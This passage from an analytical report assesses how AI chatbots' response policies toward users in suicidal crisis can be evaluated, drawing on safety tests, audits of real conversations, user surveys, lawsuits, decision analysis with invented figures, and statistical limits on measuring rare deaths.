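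They also found that one model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. It was silent in 34.2% of the conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Many safety tests would count this failure as a success because they check only for dangerous replies, but a real user might well feel dismissed.

Help and harm can also occur in the same reply. Axios reported that in Transluce's simulations, models increasingly told users to seek support while still helping with a request that should have raised concern, such as writing a farewell note. OpenAI and Anthropic had sent Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more lifelike, but the simulations still can't show whether a reply would have helped a real person.

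### Twenty thousand real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared test results with real use. They ran four published test sets on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The table shows some of their results.

| Test set | What the researchers counted | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
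|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 60.2% | 11.3% |
| 10 prompts about suicide and self-harm | Harmful replies | 29.0% | 0.4% |
| Plainly unsafe requests | Unsafe replies | 0% | 0.05% |
| Requests about suicide with a misleading context | Unsafe replies | 1.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.2 looks alarming on one test set, but it stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses in role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic, according to Axios. A developer that reports a single score may therefore have chosen, knowingly or not, a test that suits its model. Ash's results also depended on how it was tested. Its share of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% when the researchers followed the 10 prompts with a claim that the request had an innocent purpose.

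The results for the 30 questions are hard to interpret as a measure of safety because some of the questions are harmless requests for facts, such as national statistics. GPT-5.2 always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Yet the paper's abstract includes the overall share of direct answers in its figures for "enabling or harmful content", so a chatbot appears safer if it refuses to say how common suicide is.

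Stamatis and colleagues then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash whose users had consented to the use of their data. A language model flagged 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety filter had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and found a real risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm but not suicidal thoughts.

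The paper gives the failure rate as 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those flagged. The first figure is misleadingly low because most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. Even counting everything the filter caught as a real risk, only 536 conversations are known to have contained one, so the three failures amount to a rate of about 0.6%. Psychologists did not review the 19,200 conversations that the language model did not flag. If Ash had missed a veiled disclosure in one in a thousand of them, there would be 19 more failures. For this reason, the researchers call their estimate a lower bound.

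They also conclude that failures were far more common in the tests than in real use, but they measured failure differently in each. In the tests, they counted direct or harmful answers from Ash's model alone. In the real conversations, they counted cases where neither the model nor the filter provided crisis resources, which would miss a harmful reply that included a hotline number. People who choose a mental health app may also write differently from people who bring up suicide with a general-purpose chatbot.

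The real conversations included disclosures that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of risk. When the user later wrote in code alone, the filter missed the message, but the model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. This is a good reason to check real conversations as well as run tests, whatever the exact failure rate.

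### What users report

In one of the audit's three failures, Ash did not give a hotline number, but the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. An assessor could therefore record the conversation as a failure for lacking a hotline number or as a benefit for the relief the user reported.

The review of 11 studies includes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, that is an important benefit. But the reviewers rated concern about bias in the survey as high, and 90% of the respondents were lonely, so they may not resemble other users. Students who had tried Replika in a crisis and given up on it would also have been less likely to take part.

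*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines Reddit posts with an online survey of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who use chatbots for support. Posts like these can reveal reasons for confiding in a chatbot that a company would not find in its logs, but not how common those reasons are, because people who post about their chatbot are probably not typical users.

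Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants about their safety alerts. The participants appreciated hearing from a clinician, even when they felt they didn't need help, but several were surprised that a real person had called. Some wanted a clearer warning at sign-up, and one was uncomfortable about giving a stranger the phone numbers of emergency contacts. These details may be more useful than the average satisfaction score to a developer considering transfers to humans, although they come only from people who agreed to be interviewed.

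Self-reports are stronger evidence for some benefits and harms than for others. Only the user can say whether they felt relieved or dismissed, so a well-run survey is the right way to measure both. A user's belief that a chatbot saved their life is harder to assess, because they can't know what they would have done without it.

### Lawsuits and case reports

According to Axios, OpenAI, Google and other companies face several lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, and Florida has also sued OpenAI. 404 Media describes accusations that companies' products assisted or encouraged suicides. Assessors should treat the claims in a complaint as allegations until a court has tested them.

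A single authentic chat log is enough to prove that a model can produce a dangerous reply. It may also reveal a kind of failure that test designers had not considered. But NPR's account of the woman who confided only in ChatGPT can't show whether she would have told someone else if she had never used it, or whether different replies would have saved her.

It is also impossible to estimate from these cases how often chatbots cause deaths. Families may sue after a death, but a person who decides to live after a conversation has no reason to sue. So many people in crisis use chatbots that some would die even if the chatbots had no effect. By the time a court hears a case, the company may also have replaced the model several times. Newer models encouraged suicide far less often in Transluce's simulations, so a case about an old model may be weak evidence about a current one.

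### Why a good test score does not mean fewer deaths

Suppose a developer retrained its model and its DistressBench score rose from 71% to 88%. This would save lives only if real users also got better replies, including those who hint at their distress or talk for hours, and if those replies changed what users did in ways that prevented suicide attempts. The new model would also have to avoid causing as much harm in other ways, for instance by being so pleasant to talk to that users stopped calling their friends.

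The unused helpline referrals in Ajmani and colleagues' study suggest that the link between replies and actions is especially weak. In the Sona study, clinicians called the flagged people themselves and still reached fewer than half of them.

This kind of reasoning has misled doctors before. In the 1980s, they gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large randomised trial later found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

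Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict real harm, and they found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. The scores are more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. If a model readily supplies dangerous information in a test, the developer doesn't need a trial to know it should fix the model. Passing the test rules out some known failures but doesn't show whether users are safer. A trial that measured deaths would need far more people than any of the studies above.

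### Marking the rows

The developer can now mark each row of its effects table by the best evidence available. A row is supported if a study has compared a generative chatbot with an alternative among people in crisis and measured the effect. It is weakly supported if the comparison involved people not in crisis, or if the study included people in crisis but had no control group. A row with only individual accounts, simulations or less direct evidence is marked empty.

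| Effect | Best evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reached human help | Sona's clinicians contacted 31% and 42% of the people flagged in two groups, with no control group | Weakly supported |
| Meaningful relief of distress | Therapy chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in trials, mostly among people not known to be in crisis | Weakly supported |
| Felt dismissed | Individual accounts, and simulated users who left in frustration | Empty |
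| Chatbot replaced human contact | Social interaction improved in one study of people with depression or anxiety, with no control group | Empty |
| Suicide deaths | Lawsuits and case reports | Empty |

The mark for human help is higher than the evidence supports, because Sona's clinicians contacted the users, whereas options A, B and C leave the user to call for help. The relief row has a similar weakness, because the trials suggest that a therapy chatbot can ease distress but not that option B would ease it more than option A. "Felt dismissed" should be the easiest empty row to fill, since the developer could ask users about it in a short survey. So far the developer has little more than hints, such as the finding by Judd and colleagues that a model invited less conversation as signs of risk accumulated.

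The strongest evidence is on how often the model gives dangerous information, which tests measure directly. The developer left this effect out of the table, and all three options forbid giving such information. The two rows that count most heavily against option C, lost human contact and deaths, are empty. Anyone who scores the options now will have to fill them with expert judgement, and the result may depend more on those guesses than on all the trials and tests combined.

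## Scoring and weighting the options

Even if experts fill the empty rows of the effects table with their best guesses, the developer has to choose between options that each do well on some rows and badly on others. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), assessors convert every result to a value between 0 and 1, weight the values and combine them into one score per option with a formula called an aggregation rule. The judgements are harder than the arithmetic, which can be done in a spreadsheet. In the invented example, the developer has to decide how many people's relief matters as much as one life.

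### From results to values

A value function converts a result into a value. The simplest is a straight line:

value = (result − worst) / (best − worst)

In the invented table, the worst death rate is 50 per 100,000 and the best is 0. Option B's rate of 25 therefore gets a value of (25 − 50) / (0 − 50) = 0.5. A higher value is always better, even when the row measures a harm.

Scoring on a straight line means treating each step along the scale as equally important, which assessors sometimes reject. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) gives the example of Drug X, a hypothetical arthritis drug. On a scale from 0 to 100, the value was 100 if no patients developed cancer, 50 if 0.5% did, 20 if 1% did and zero if 2% did. The value fell by 50 points as the cancer rate rose from zero to 0.5%, but by only 20 points as it rose from 1% to 2%.

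A linear scale seems right for deaths, since the forty-fifth death is as bad as the fifth for the person who dies. It is less obviously right for distress, where a fall from 9 to 6 on a 10-point scale may matter more than a fall from 4 to 1. The invented table records both as relief, without distinguishing them.

### Swing weights

The next step is to weight the effects. For each one, a panel considers how large the swing is between the worst and best ends of the scale, which is a matter of fact, and judges how much that swing matters. The panel gives 100 to the swing that matters most and rates the others against it.

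A swing weight measures the importance of moving from one end of an effect's scale to the other, not the importance of the effect in general, as Angelis and Phillips point out. Death is the most serious effect in the invented table, but if its scale ran only from 5 to 0 per 100,000, a panel could reasonably care more about 30,000 people reaching human help. The scale in the table runs from 50 to 0, and the panel in the example gives deaths the highest weight. The last column shows each weight divided by the total of 200.

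| Effect (invented figures) | Swing from worst to best, per 100,000 people | Swing weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide deaths | 50 fewer | 100 | 0.50 |
| Reached human help | 30,000 more | 50 | 0.25 |
| Meaningful relief of distress | 60,000 more | 20 | 0.10 |
| Felt dismissed | 40,000 fewer | 15 | 0.075 |
| Chatbot replaced human contact | 20,000 fewer | 15 | 0.075 |

Panels tend to think that every effect is important. EMA's facilitators countered this by asking whether the weights still made sense when added together. For example, two swings with weights of 70 and 30 should together matter as much as one with a weight of 100. Groups often lowered their smaller weights in response. In the invented example, the four smaller weights add up to 100, so the panel must believe that preventing 50 deaths is worth as much as moving all four other effects from worst to best.

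Another bad habit, which is harder to catch, is giving an effect less weight because its data are poor. Angelis and Phillips say experts are often happy to do this. For a chatbot, it would reduce the weight on deaths, which have the poorest data. Doubts about data should affect the estimated results and the range of figures the developer tests, while the weight should depend only on how much the swing would matter if it happened.

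In the EMA's model of the lupus drug belimumab, changing one weight changed which option ranked first. The row for potential serious harms, which the assessors had filled in by judgement, carried 16% of the total weight. With that row included, the low dose scored 42, the placebo 40 and the high dose 38. The group then set the weight to zero because no such harms had occurred in the trials, and the high dose scored 46 against 33 for each of the other options. Angelis and Phillips present this as a success because it helped the assessors resolve their disagreement. But a weight of zero means that the harm would not matter even if it occurred. The assessors presumably meant that it was unlikely, and a trial can easily miss a rare harm.

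### The scores

The usual aggregation rule is additive. Assessors multiply each value (v) by its weight (w) and add up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

The table gives the values for the three options. The last column shows how much each row adds to or subtracts from option B's lead over option A.

| Effect (invented figures) | A | B | C | B's weighted gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
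| Suicide deaths | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.0500 |
| Reached human help | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.0250 |
| Meaningful relief of distress | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.0350 |
| Felt dismissed | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.0413 |
| Chatbot replaced human contact | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.0225 |
| Additive score | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.253 | +0.0288 |

Option B scores highest, with A close behind and C well behind both. The last column, which lists the differences by effect, is more informative than the total scores. EMA's project team also found that assessors preferred a chart of such differences to one of total scores, perhaps because they already compare a drug with a placebo one effect at a time. Here, B's largest gain comes from making fewer people feel dismissed. That gain is larger than B's entire lead, but there is almost no real evidence on how often chatbots make people feel this way.

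### What one death counts for

The weights imply how much preventing one death counts relative to each of the other outcomes. In the invented example, preventing 50 deaths is worth 0.50 points, or 0.01 per death, and getting 30,000 people to human help is worth 0.25 points, or about 0.0000083 per person. Preventing one death therefore counts as much as getting 1,200 people to human help. By the same calculation, it counts as much as 6,000 people feeling relief, about 5,300 people being spared a feeling of dismissal, or about 2,700 people keeping up their contact with friends and relatives.

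The developer should show these rates to the panel before it accepts the weights. With weights of 100 for death and 20 for relief, one death counts as much as 6,000 missed chances of relief, but a panel member who sees only the weights could easily think the ratio is five to one. If she thinks one death should count as much as 20,000 people relieved, the weight for relief should be 6.

The rate also shows why the common practice of giving deaths a weight of 100, whatever the length of the scale, is a mistake. If the invented scale had run from 500 deaths to 0 and the panel had kept the same weights, one death would have counted as much as only 120 people reaching help. The panel would have unintentionally cut the value of a life by nine-tenths.

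Drug X shows how such a rate can go unnoticed. Its assessors had to compare cutting deaths from 3% of patients to none with raising the share of patients who reach ACR 70, a large improvement in arthritis symptoms, from none to all. They found this difficult but agreed after discussion that the two changes were about equal in value. On straight-line scales, this means that one death counted as much as 33 patients reaching ACR 70. Patients who reached ACR 70 also counted towards two easier targets, so the rate was closer to 16 patients per death. EMA's report gives the weights but neither rate. Assessors who had seen the rates might have accepted them, since severe arthritis is painful and lasting, or they might have redone the weighting.

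### The EMA's field tests

The EMA's project team tried the method at national drug agencies in France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain between October 2010 and February 2011. Each one-day workshop had four to six participants, always including clinical assessors and experts in the disease. A facilitator asked questions and projected the growing model onto a screen.

Nineteen participants completed a questionnaire, rating their agency's usual process before the workshop and the modelling after it on a seven-point scale. The modelling scored an average of 1.12 points higher. The largest difference, 2.95 points, was for how easily participants could test the effect of different perspectives. The next largest, 2.47, was for exploring how more or less uncertainty would change the balance. The median participant rated the modelling higher on 14 of the 20 questions.

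The project team evaluated its own workshops and had no comparison group, so the ratings may be too favorable. The agencies had also picked drugs they thought suitable. A chatbot panel would probably need longer than a day, since the workshop participants already knew their drug well and had its trial data at hand.

The project team also regretted recording the weights without the assessors' reasons. Writing them down would have added an hour or two to each session. A chatbot developer should take that time, because critics will ask why a death counts as much as 1,200 people reaching help, and they will want a better reason than that the panel agreed.

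Regulators have since used the method sparingly. The EMA accepts such models from companies but does not require them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) describes one that a company submitted to support using a human papillomavirus vaccine to prevent anal cancer. Vaccination scored 66 and no vaccination 46, and changing the model's assumptions made little difference. The example does not show how well the method works for a close decision, such as the one between options A and B.

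### When good results hide a terrible one

An additive score allows good results on some rows to make up for any result on another, however bad. For example, a fourth option might have the worst death rate on the invented scale, 50 per 100,000, and the best possible result on every other row. Its additive score would be 0.50, almost level with option A's 0.511 and nearly twice option C's. Yet for every 100,000 people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, 30 more would die than under option A.

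Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared additive scoring with other rules. One is the product rule, which raises each value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

score = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃ × v₄^w₄ × v₅^w₅

If any value is 0, the whole score is 0. Another is the Scale Loss Score, for which a lower number is better:

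loss = (1/v₁)^s₁ + (1/v₂)^s₂ + (1/v₃)^s₃ + (1/v₄)^s₄ + (1/v₅)^s₅

Here a value of 0 makes the loss infinite. The exponents (s) are adjusted weights, chosen so that the trade-off between effects at the middle of the scales is the same as under the additive rule. Assessors find s for each effect by solving w/(1 − w) = s/(1 − s) × 2^(2s − 1), where w is the original weight. For example, a weight of 0.50 stays the same, while 0.25 becomes about 0.30.

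| Option (invented figures) | Additive score | Product score | Scale Loss Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.511 | 0.48 | 6.04 |
| B | 0.540 | 0.53 | 5.82 |
| C | 0.253 | 0.18 | 8.08 |
| Worst death rate, best elsewhere | 0.50 | 0 | Infinite |

All three rules put B first, A second and C behind both. They disagree only about the extreme option.

Menzies and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated trials of two imaginary treatments, each with one benefit and one risk of equal weight. They ran 2,500 trials for each of 729 combinations. When one treatment was clearly better on both counts, it came out ahead under every rule. The results diverged when one treatment was extreme. In one comparison, the first treatment helped 50% of patients and harmed 50%, while the second helped 20% and harmed 10%. The first came out clearly ahead in 2% of trials under the additive rule,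 70% under the product rule and 90% under the Scale Loss Score.

The choice of rule also mattered with real data. Menzies and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two antidepressants and a placebo, giving equal weight to improvement in depression and to each of three side effects. The probability that fluoxetine had a better benefit-risk balance than the placebo was 7.2% under the additive rule, 37.0% under the product rule and 47.3% under the Scale Loss Score. The last two figures were higher because those rules heavily penalised the placebo for helping so few patients.

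They recommend the product rule or the Scale Loss Score over additive scoring, partly because these rules satisfy two principles: assessors should never choose a treatment with almost no benefit or extreme risk, and they should accept a larger increase in risk for the same gain when the existing benefit is small. But Saint-Hilary had helped develop the Scale Loss Score to satisfy these principles. The simulations therefore mainly confirm that the rules behave as designed, and can't establish that a panel ought to accept the principles.

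The product rule and the Scale Loss Score also have the advantage of being less sensitive than the additive rule to correlations between effects. A user who feels dismissed, for instance, is probably less likely to seek help. When Menzies and colleagues added a strong correlation between benefit and risk, the chance of recommending a given treatment shifted by at least five percentage points in 13.9% of cases under the additive rule, 6.0% under the product rule and 3.4% under the Scale Loss Score.

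The product rule and the Scale Loss Score are also worse than the additive rule at separating two poor options, which matters more for chatbots than for drugs. In one simulated comparison, both treatments harmed 90% of patients, but one helped 90% and the other 80%. The additive rule clearly favoured the better treatment in 75% of trials, compared with 27% for the product rule and 23% for the Scale Loss Score. Menzies and colleagues reply that nobody should recommend either treatment. A drug regulator can refuse both, but a chatbot has to follow some response policy, so its developer may need to identify the better of two bad ones.

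### A ceiling on deaths

The developer could instead set a fixed ceiling, such as 30 deaths per 100,000, rule out any option above it, and use additive scores to choose among the rest. In the invented example, this excludes option C and the extreme option, and B still beats A.

A ceiling is cruder than the product rule but has advantages here. It applies only to deaths, whereas the product rule also gives a score of 0 to an option with no deaths if 40% of users feel dismissed, because that is the worst result on the scale for feeling dismissed. A ceiling also keeps the exchange rate between outcomes constant for the options that pass. Under the product rule, one death counts as much as about 800 people reaching help when the developer starts from option A, 1,200 from B and 2,400 from C, which would be hard to explain to a panel.

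Finally, a ceiling makes the limit explicit, while the product rule places it wherever the scale ends. If the developer extended the invented scale for deaths from 50 to 100 and doubled the swing weight to match, the additive ranking would stay the same. Under the product rule, however, the extreme option would rise from 0 to 0.630, slightly above option A's 0.626.

The drawback of a ceiling is its sharp cutoff. An option with 29 deaths passes and one with 31 fails, even though no study is likely to tell them apart. The developer could reduce this problem by using the ceiling to trigger closer review rather than automatic rejection. It should also set the limit relative to the option with the fewest deaths, since some people in crisis will die under any policy. With those changes, additive scoring below a ceiling seems the best rule for this decision, mainly because ordinary people can understand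 and dispute it.

### Whose weights count

EMA's project team acknowledged that decision theory gives no guidance on whose values to use beyond those of the decision maker. Relying on the decision maker's values is reasonable for a regulator that acts on the public's behalf, but less so for a chatbot company, whose wish to avoid lawsuits could lead it to choose weights that favour option A.

Several groups are better candidates for setting the weights, but each has a limitation. People who have been suicidal know what it is like to be turned away, but none of them can speak for those who died. Clinicians know what treatment can achieve, though they mostly meet people who have reached treatment. Bereaved families understand the harm a death causes better than anyone, but some may refuse to put a number on it. Any member of the public could face a crisis one day, but most would have to imagine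 what it is like.

Chatbot users and experts are likely to disagree about the weights. A third of the people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues had turned to a chatbot because they feared that another person would judge them. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three were often or always likely to use one. The experts in the same study considered connection with other people essential. The survey respondents would probably give more weight to the harm of feeling dismissed, and the experts more to reaching human help, although the researchers did not ask either group for weights.

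The wider public might agree with the experts. In *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, a German survey of 2,108 people, respondents strongly preferred a psychotherapist to AI. But cost mattered even more to them than who provided the treatment, and a free chatbot has an advantage on cost.

Each group could set its own weights, and the developer could score the options separately with each set, without first deciding which group is right. If every group prefers the same option, the disagreement about weights does not affect the decision. Otherwise, the developer should publish the disagreement and explain its choice rather than average the weights, which would hide the conflict.

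### What preference studies have asked

Workshops reach only a few people, so researchers often use a discrete choice experiment to learn what larger groups value. Respondents choose repeatedly between invented services that differ in several features, and researchers work out how much each feature matters from what people gave up to get it. In best-worst scaling, a related method, respondents pick the best and worst items from a set. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) reviews this method.

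In *Trade-offs in mental health support*, Neuendorf, Angermayr and Scherr (2026) used best-worst scaling to narrow 24 features of good communication to six, then ran a choice experiment with 1,011 American adults. For chatbots and other digital services, respondents cared most about attentive listening and the ability to assess several symptoms at once. The finding on listening supports keeping a row for feeling dismissed. But the scenarios concerned depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and the six features did not include the risk of death.

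Studies that deal more directly with suicide have the same gap. The protocol for *A web-based video messaging intervention for suicide prevention in men* includes a choice experiment with seven features, which the researchers refined through interviews with seven men who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The features include cost, waiting time and whether the service is online, by phone or face to face. All seven describe the service rather than what happens to the men who use it.

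A Japanese survey, *AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention?*, asked 1,024 adults with symptoms of depression which kinds of crisis chat they would use when suicidal. About 20% would use an AI chat and 21% a human one, with considerable overlap, while 75% would use neither. A panel drawn from everyone who has been suicidal may therefore be mostly people who would never confide in a chatbot, so the developer should make sure it includes enough people who have confided in one.

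No published study appears to have asked people who have been suicidal how they would weigh deaths against a chatbot's other effects. But people with experience of mental illness can complete choice experiments. Kaambwa, Fuss and colleagues (2026) ran one with eight features among Australians who provide or receive peer support (*Lived experience preferences for mental health peer support services*). A developer could adapt the method by describing each response policy with the five rows of the effects table. It would have to present the death rates carefully, because many people can't easily picture the difference between 20 and 25 in 100,000.

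### When to ask

People in crisis now are the most affected by the decision but the hardest to survey. A long questionnaire about death could harm them, and they may not be able to give meaningful consent. Their answers would also be difficult to use, because someone who wants to die tonight may not count death as a harm but may do so again next month.

Psychiatric services have a partial solution in joint crisis plans, which some patients write with their clinicians while they are well to record what they want to happen if they become ill again. Farrelly, Brown and colleagues analysed 221 of these plans in *What service users with psychotic disorders want in a mental health crisis* (2014), and note that some clinicians worry that patients will make unwise choices. The plans set a precedent for giving authority to preferences that people express before a crisis, but each plan governs only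 the care of the patient who wrote it, whereas a panel's weights would affect strangers.

Asking people afterwards also carries risks. Roberts, in *More Than a Story*, warns that badly handled consultation can re-traumatise people who have been suicidal. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts partly because writing about trauma is less risky than talking about it, and because leaving a survey is easier than ending an interview. They also linked to sources of help throughout. A developer could take the same precautions and have people set weights in writing, at their own pace, before any group discussion.

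### Whether deaths belong on the scale at all

Some people will reject the whole exercise because they think nobody should trade deaths against comfort. The users who feel relieved and the users who die are different people. Missing out on relief is a modest and perhaps temporary loss for each person, and on this view no number of such losses adds up to one as serious as a death. Critics may also fear that a formula will make the trade seem respectable and let a company point to its satisfied users when someone dies.

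The usual reply is that every response policy makes such a trade, whether or not anyone writes it down. In the invented example, a developer that chooses option B accepts five more deaths per 100,000 people than under A, while one that chooses A leaves 21,000 more people without relief and 3,000 more without human help. Refusing to calculate these consequences does not change them, and it makes them harder to criticise.

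Regulators also make some of these trade-offs openly. Chisholm and colleagues describe the FDA's first use of multi-criteria decision analysis, to assess the heart drug ticagrelor, in which experts weighed deaths from heart disease and fatal bleeding against events such as non-fatal heart attacks and strokes. Even the non-fatal events are much more serious than an upsetting conversation with a chatbot, so the precedent applies only in part.

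The objection fails if it means that preventing a death always outweighs everything else. Suppose a hypothetical option D had 19 deaths per 100,000, one fewer than option A, but the worst possible result on every other row. Nobody would reach human help or feel relief, 40% of users would feel dismissed and 20% would lose human contact. A rule that always puts deaths first would require the developer to choose D. Few people would agree with that choice, and because the death estimates are the least certain in the table, a wrong guess could determine the decision.

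A weaker version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that deaths can be weighed against serious matters, such as reaching treatment, but not against relief or hurt feelings. Without those two rows, option A in the invented example scores 0.468 and B scores 0.420, so anyone who holds this view should prefer A.

The reply also has a gap, because it shows that every choice implies some trade but not that any particular rate is acceptable. People do give up some length of their own lives for comfort. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* cites research in which people with advanced cancer valued avoiding severe pain about as much as an extra year of life. Another study of adults with cancer found that some preferred comfort, some preferred longer survival, and others were willing to trade one for the other. But these patients were choosing for themselves,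 while a response policy imposes one rate on everyone.

Compared with option A, option B raises the average user's risk of death by 1 in 20,000 and their chance of relief by 21 percentage points. Many people might accept that trade, and its defenders could argue that no user knows beforehand which group they will be in. But the added risk probably falls mainly on users who are especially isolated or unwell, and nobody has asked them whether they would accept it.

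The strongest reason to score deaths alongside the other outcomes is therefore that it discloses the trade-off. About three-quarters of option B's weighted gains over A come from relief and from fewer people feeling dismissed. A developer that adopts B because of these scores should be willing to say publicly that it accepts an estimated five more deaths per 100,000 people, mainly to give people more comfort. If it can't defend that statement to the panel, it should change the weights or choose option A.

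## Estimating rare severe harms

In the invented example, suicide deaths carry half the total weight, and options A and B differ by only five deaths per 100,000 people. A real developer would want to measure that difference instead of guessing it. Drug companies have the same trouble measuring rare side effects, and they seldom manage it before a drug goes on sale.

### Why trials miss rare harms

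Companies usually make a trial just large enough to detect the benefit they hope for, which many patients experience, so trials leave the most uncertainty about harms. This may explain why, in the EMA project team's workshops, whether the preferred option changed depended mainly on the weights given to harms.

The number of people a trial needs for each option is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

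p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome under the two options. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies the formula to options A and B.

| Effect (invented figures) | A | B | People needed per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt dismissed | 30% | 8% | About 50 |
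| Meaningful relief of distress | 15% | 36% | About 65 |
| Chatbot replaced human contact | 2% | 8% | About 200 |
| Reached human help | 12% | 15% | About 2,000 |
| Suicide deaths per 100,000 | 20 | 25 | About 1.41 million |

A trial with a little over 2,000 people per option could probably settle the comparisons in the first four rows, but the developer would learn almost nothing about deaths. Larger differences are much easier to detect, because the required sample size shrinks with the square of the difference. Distinguishing option C's 45 deaths from option A's 20 would take about 82,000 people per option. The developer might therefore show that C is more dangerous than A without ever learning whether A or B is safer.

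### The rule of three

A trial in which nobody dies may seem reassuring, but a simple calculation shows how little it rules out. If each person has a probability p of dying, the chance that none of n people die is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n users dies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 2.996, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a death rate above 25 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3/0.00025 = 12,000 users without a death.

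The Therabot trial had 210 participants. If about half of them used the chatbot and none died, the upper limit would be 3/105, or about 2,900 deaths per 100,000. That is more than 100 times option B's invented rate, and higher than the suicide rate in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, which is 1.6%, or 1,600 per 100,000. Even if all 1,274 participants in the Sona study survived, the study could exclude only rates above about 235 per 100,000.

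A larger trial would probably have at least one death. Under option A, the safest of the three, an average of 2.4 deaths would be expected among 12,000 people, with a 9% chance of none. The rule was designed for harms that may not occur at all, but some people in crisis die under any policy.

### Enough users, but no outcomes

Comparing deaths under options A and B would require about 2.8 million people in total. Most drug companies could not recruit that many, but OpenAI could if about 1.35 million people in crisis use ChatGPT each week. Many of them probably return from week to week, so recruiting 2.8 million different people would take longer than two or three weeks.

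The company would not know which users had died, because a user who stops writing may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. To find out, it would have to match accounts to death registers. That requires real names and dates of birth, not just email addresses, as well as users' permission and arrangements with each country.

Learning of only some deaths would help less than one might expect. If the company learned of one death in ten under both options, it would need about 14 million people per option to detect the difference in death rates. It would probably also miss a larger share of deaths under one option than the other. Relatives who find a long conversation on a phone may be more likely to contact the company than those who find a short refusal. If the company heard about 10% of deaths under option A and 15% under option B, it would count 2 and 3.75 per 100,000. Option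 B would then seem almost twice as deadly as A, although its true death rate is only a quarter higher.

A better plan would be to ask some users for permission to trace them. About 164,000 volunteers would be enough to compare options A and C. This would be a very large study, but the company has hundreds of millions of users to invite.

### Natalizumab

One of the best-documented rare severe harms comes from natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug in the PrOACT-URL example. According to *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation*, the FDA approved it in 2004 based on interim results from two large trials. Within months, doctors had found three cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection. The JC virus, which causes PML, is common and normally harmless, but it can attack the brain when the immune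 system is weakened. PML kills about 20% of the natalizumab patients who develop it and leaves 40% of the survivors seriously disabled.

The manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005. Researchers then looked for PML in people who had already taken the drug and found no new cases, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. The rate of PML in the trials was 1 per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8, according to Alroughani, Aref and colleagues (2014) in *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*.

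When advisers met in March 2006, FDA staff still considered the risk from natalizumab "not well quantified", Psychiatric Times reported. All 12 advisers voted to bring the drug back, though five opposed its use as a first treatment. That June the FDA allowed it to return for patients who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* adds that patients were not to combine it with other drugs that alter the immune system. Doctors, infusion centres and their pharmacies had to register before they could prescribe or supply it, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA acknowledged that more patients would die, FDAnews (2006) reported.

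The FDA therefore acted before it knew the size of the risk. It limited the drug to patients with the most to gain and required doctors to watch for the infection.

The risk turned out to be higher than the trials had suggested. By May 2013 there had been 359 cases, or 3.04 per 1,000 patients, which is above the upper limit of the trials' confidence interval. The likely reason is that PML takes time to develop. The review *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives the incidence for each year of treatment:

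| Year of treatment | PML cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| First | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.67 |
| Third | 1.84 |
| Fourth | 2.36 |
| Fifth | 2.33 |

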